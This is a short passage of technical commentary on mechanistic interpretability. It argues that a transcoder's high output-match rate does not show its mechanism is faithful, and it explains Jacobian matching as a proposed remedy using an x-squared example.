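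*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested a transcoder replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The replacement's top prediction matched the original model's 98.7 per cent of the time. The paper found no circuit for extracting information at that size, and it concludes from the match rate that poor decomposition was not the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can give the right outputs by a different mechanism, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues about transcoders in general.

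*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. Suppose a layer computes $x^2$ and the training data contain only 0 and 1. A transcoder that computes $x$ would have no error on those inputs, but its slope at 1 would be 1 instead of 2. Matching slopes would expose that difference, though only near the training inputs.
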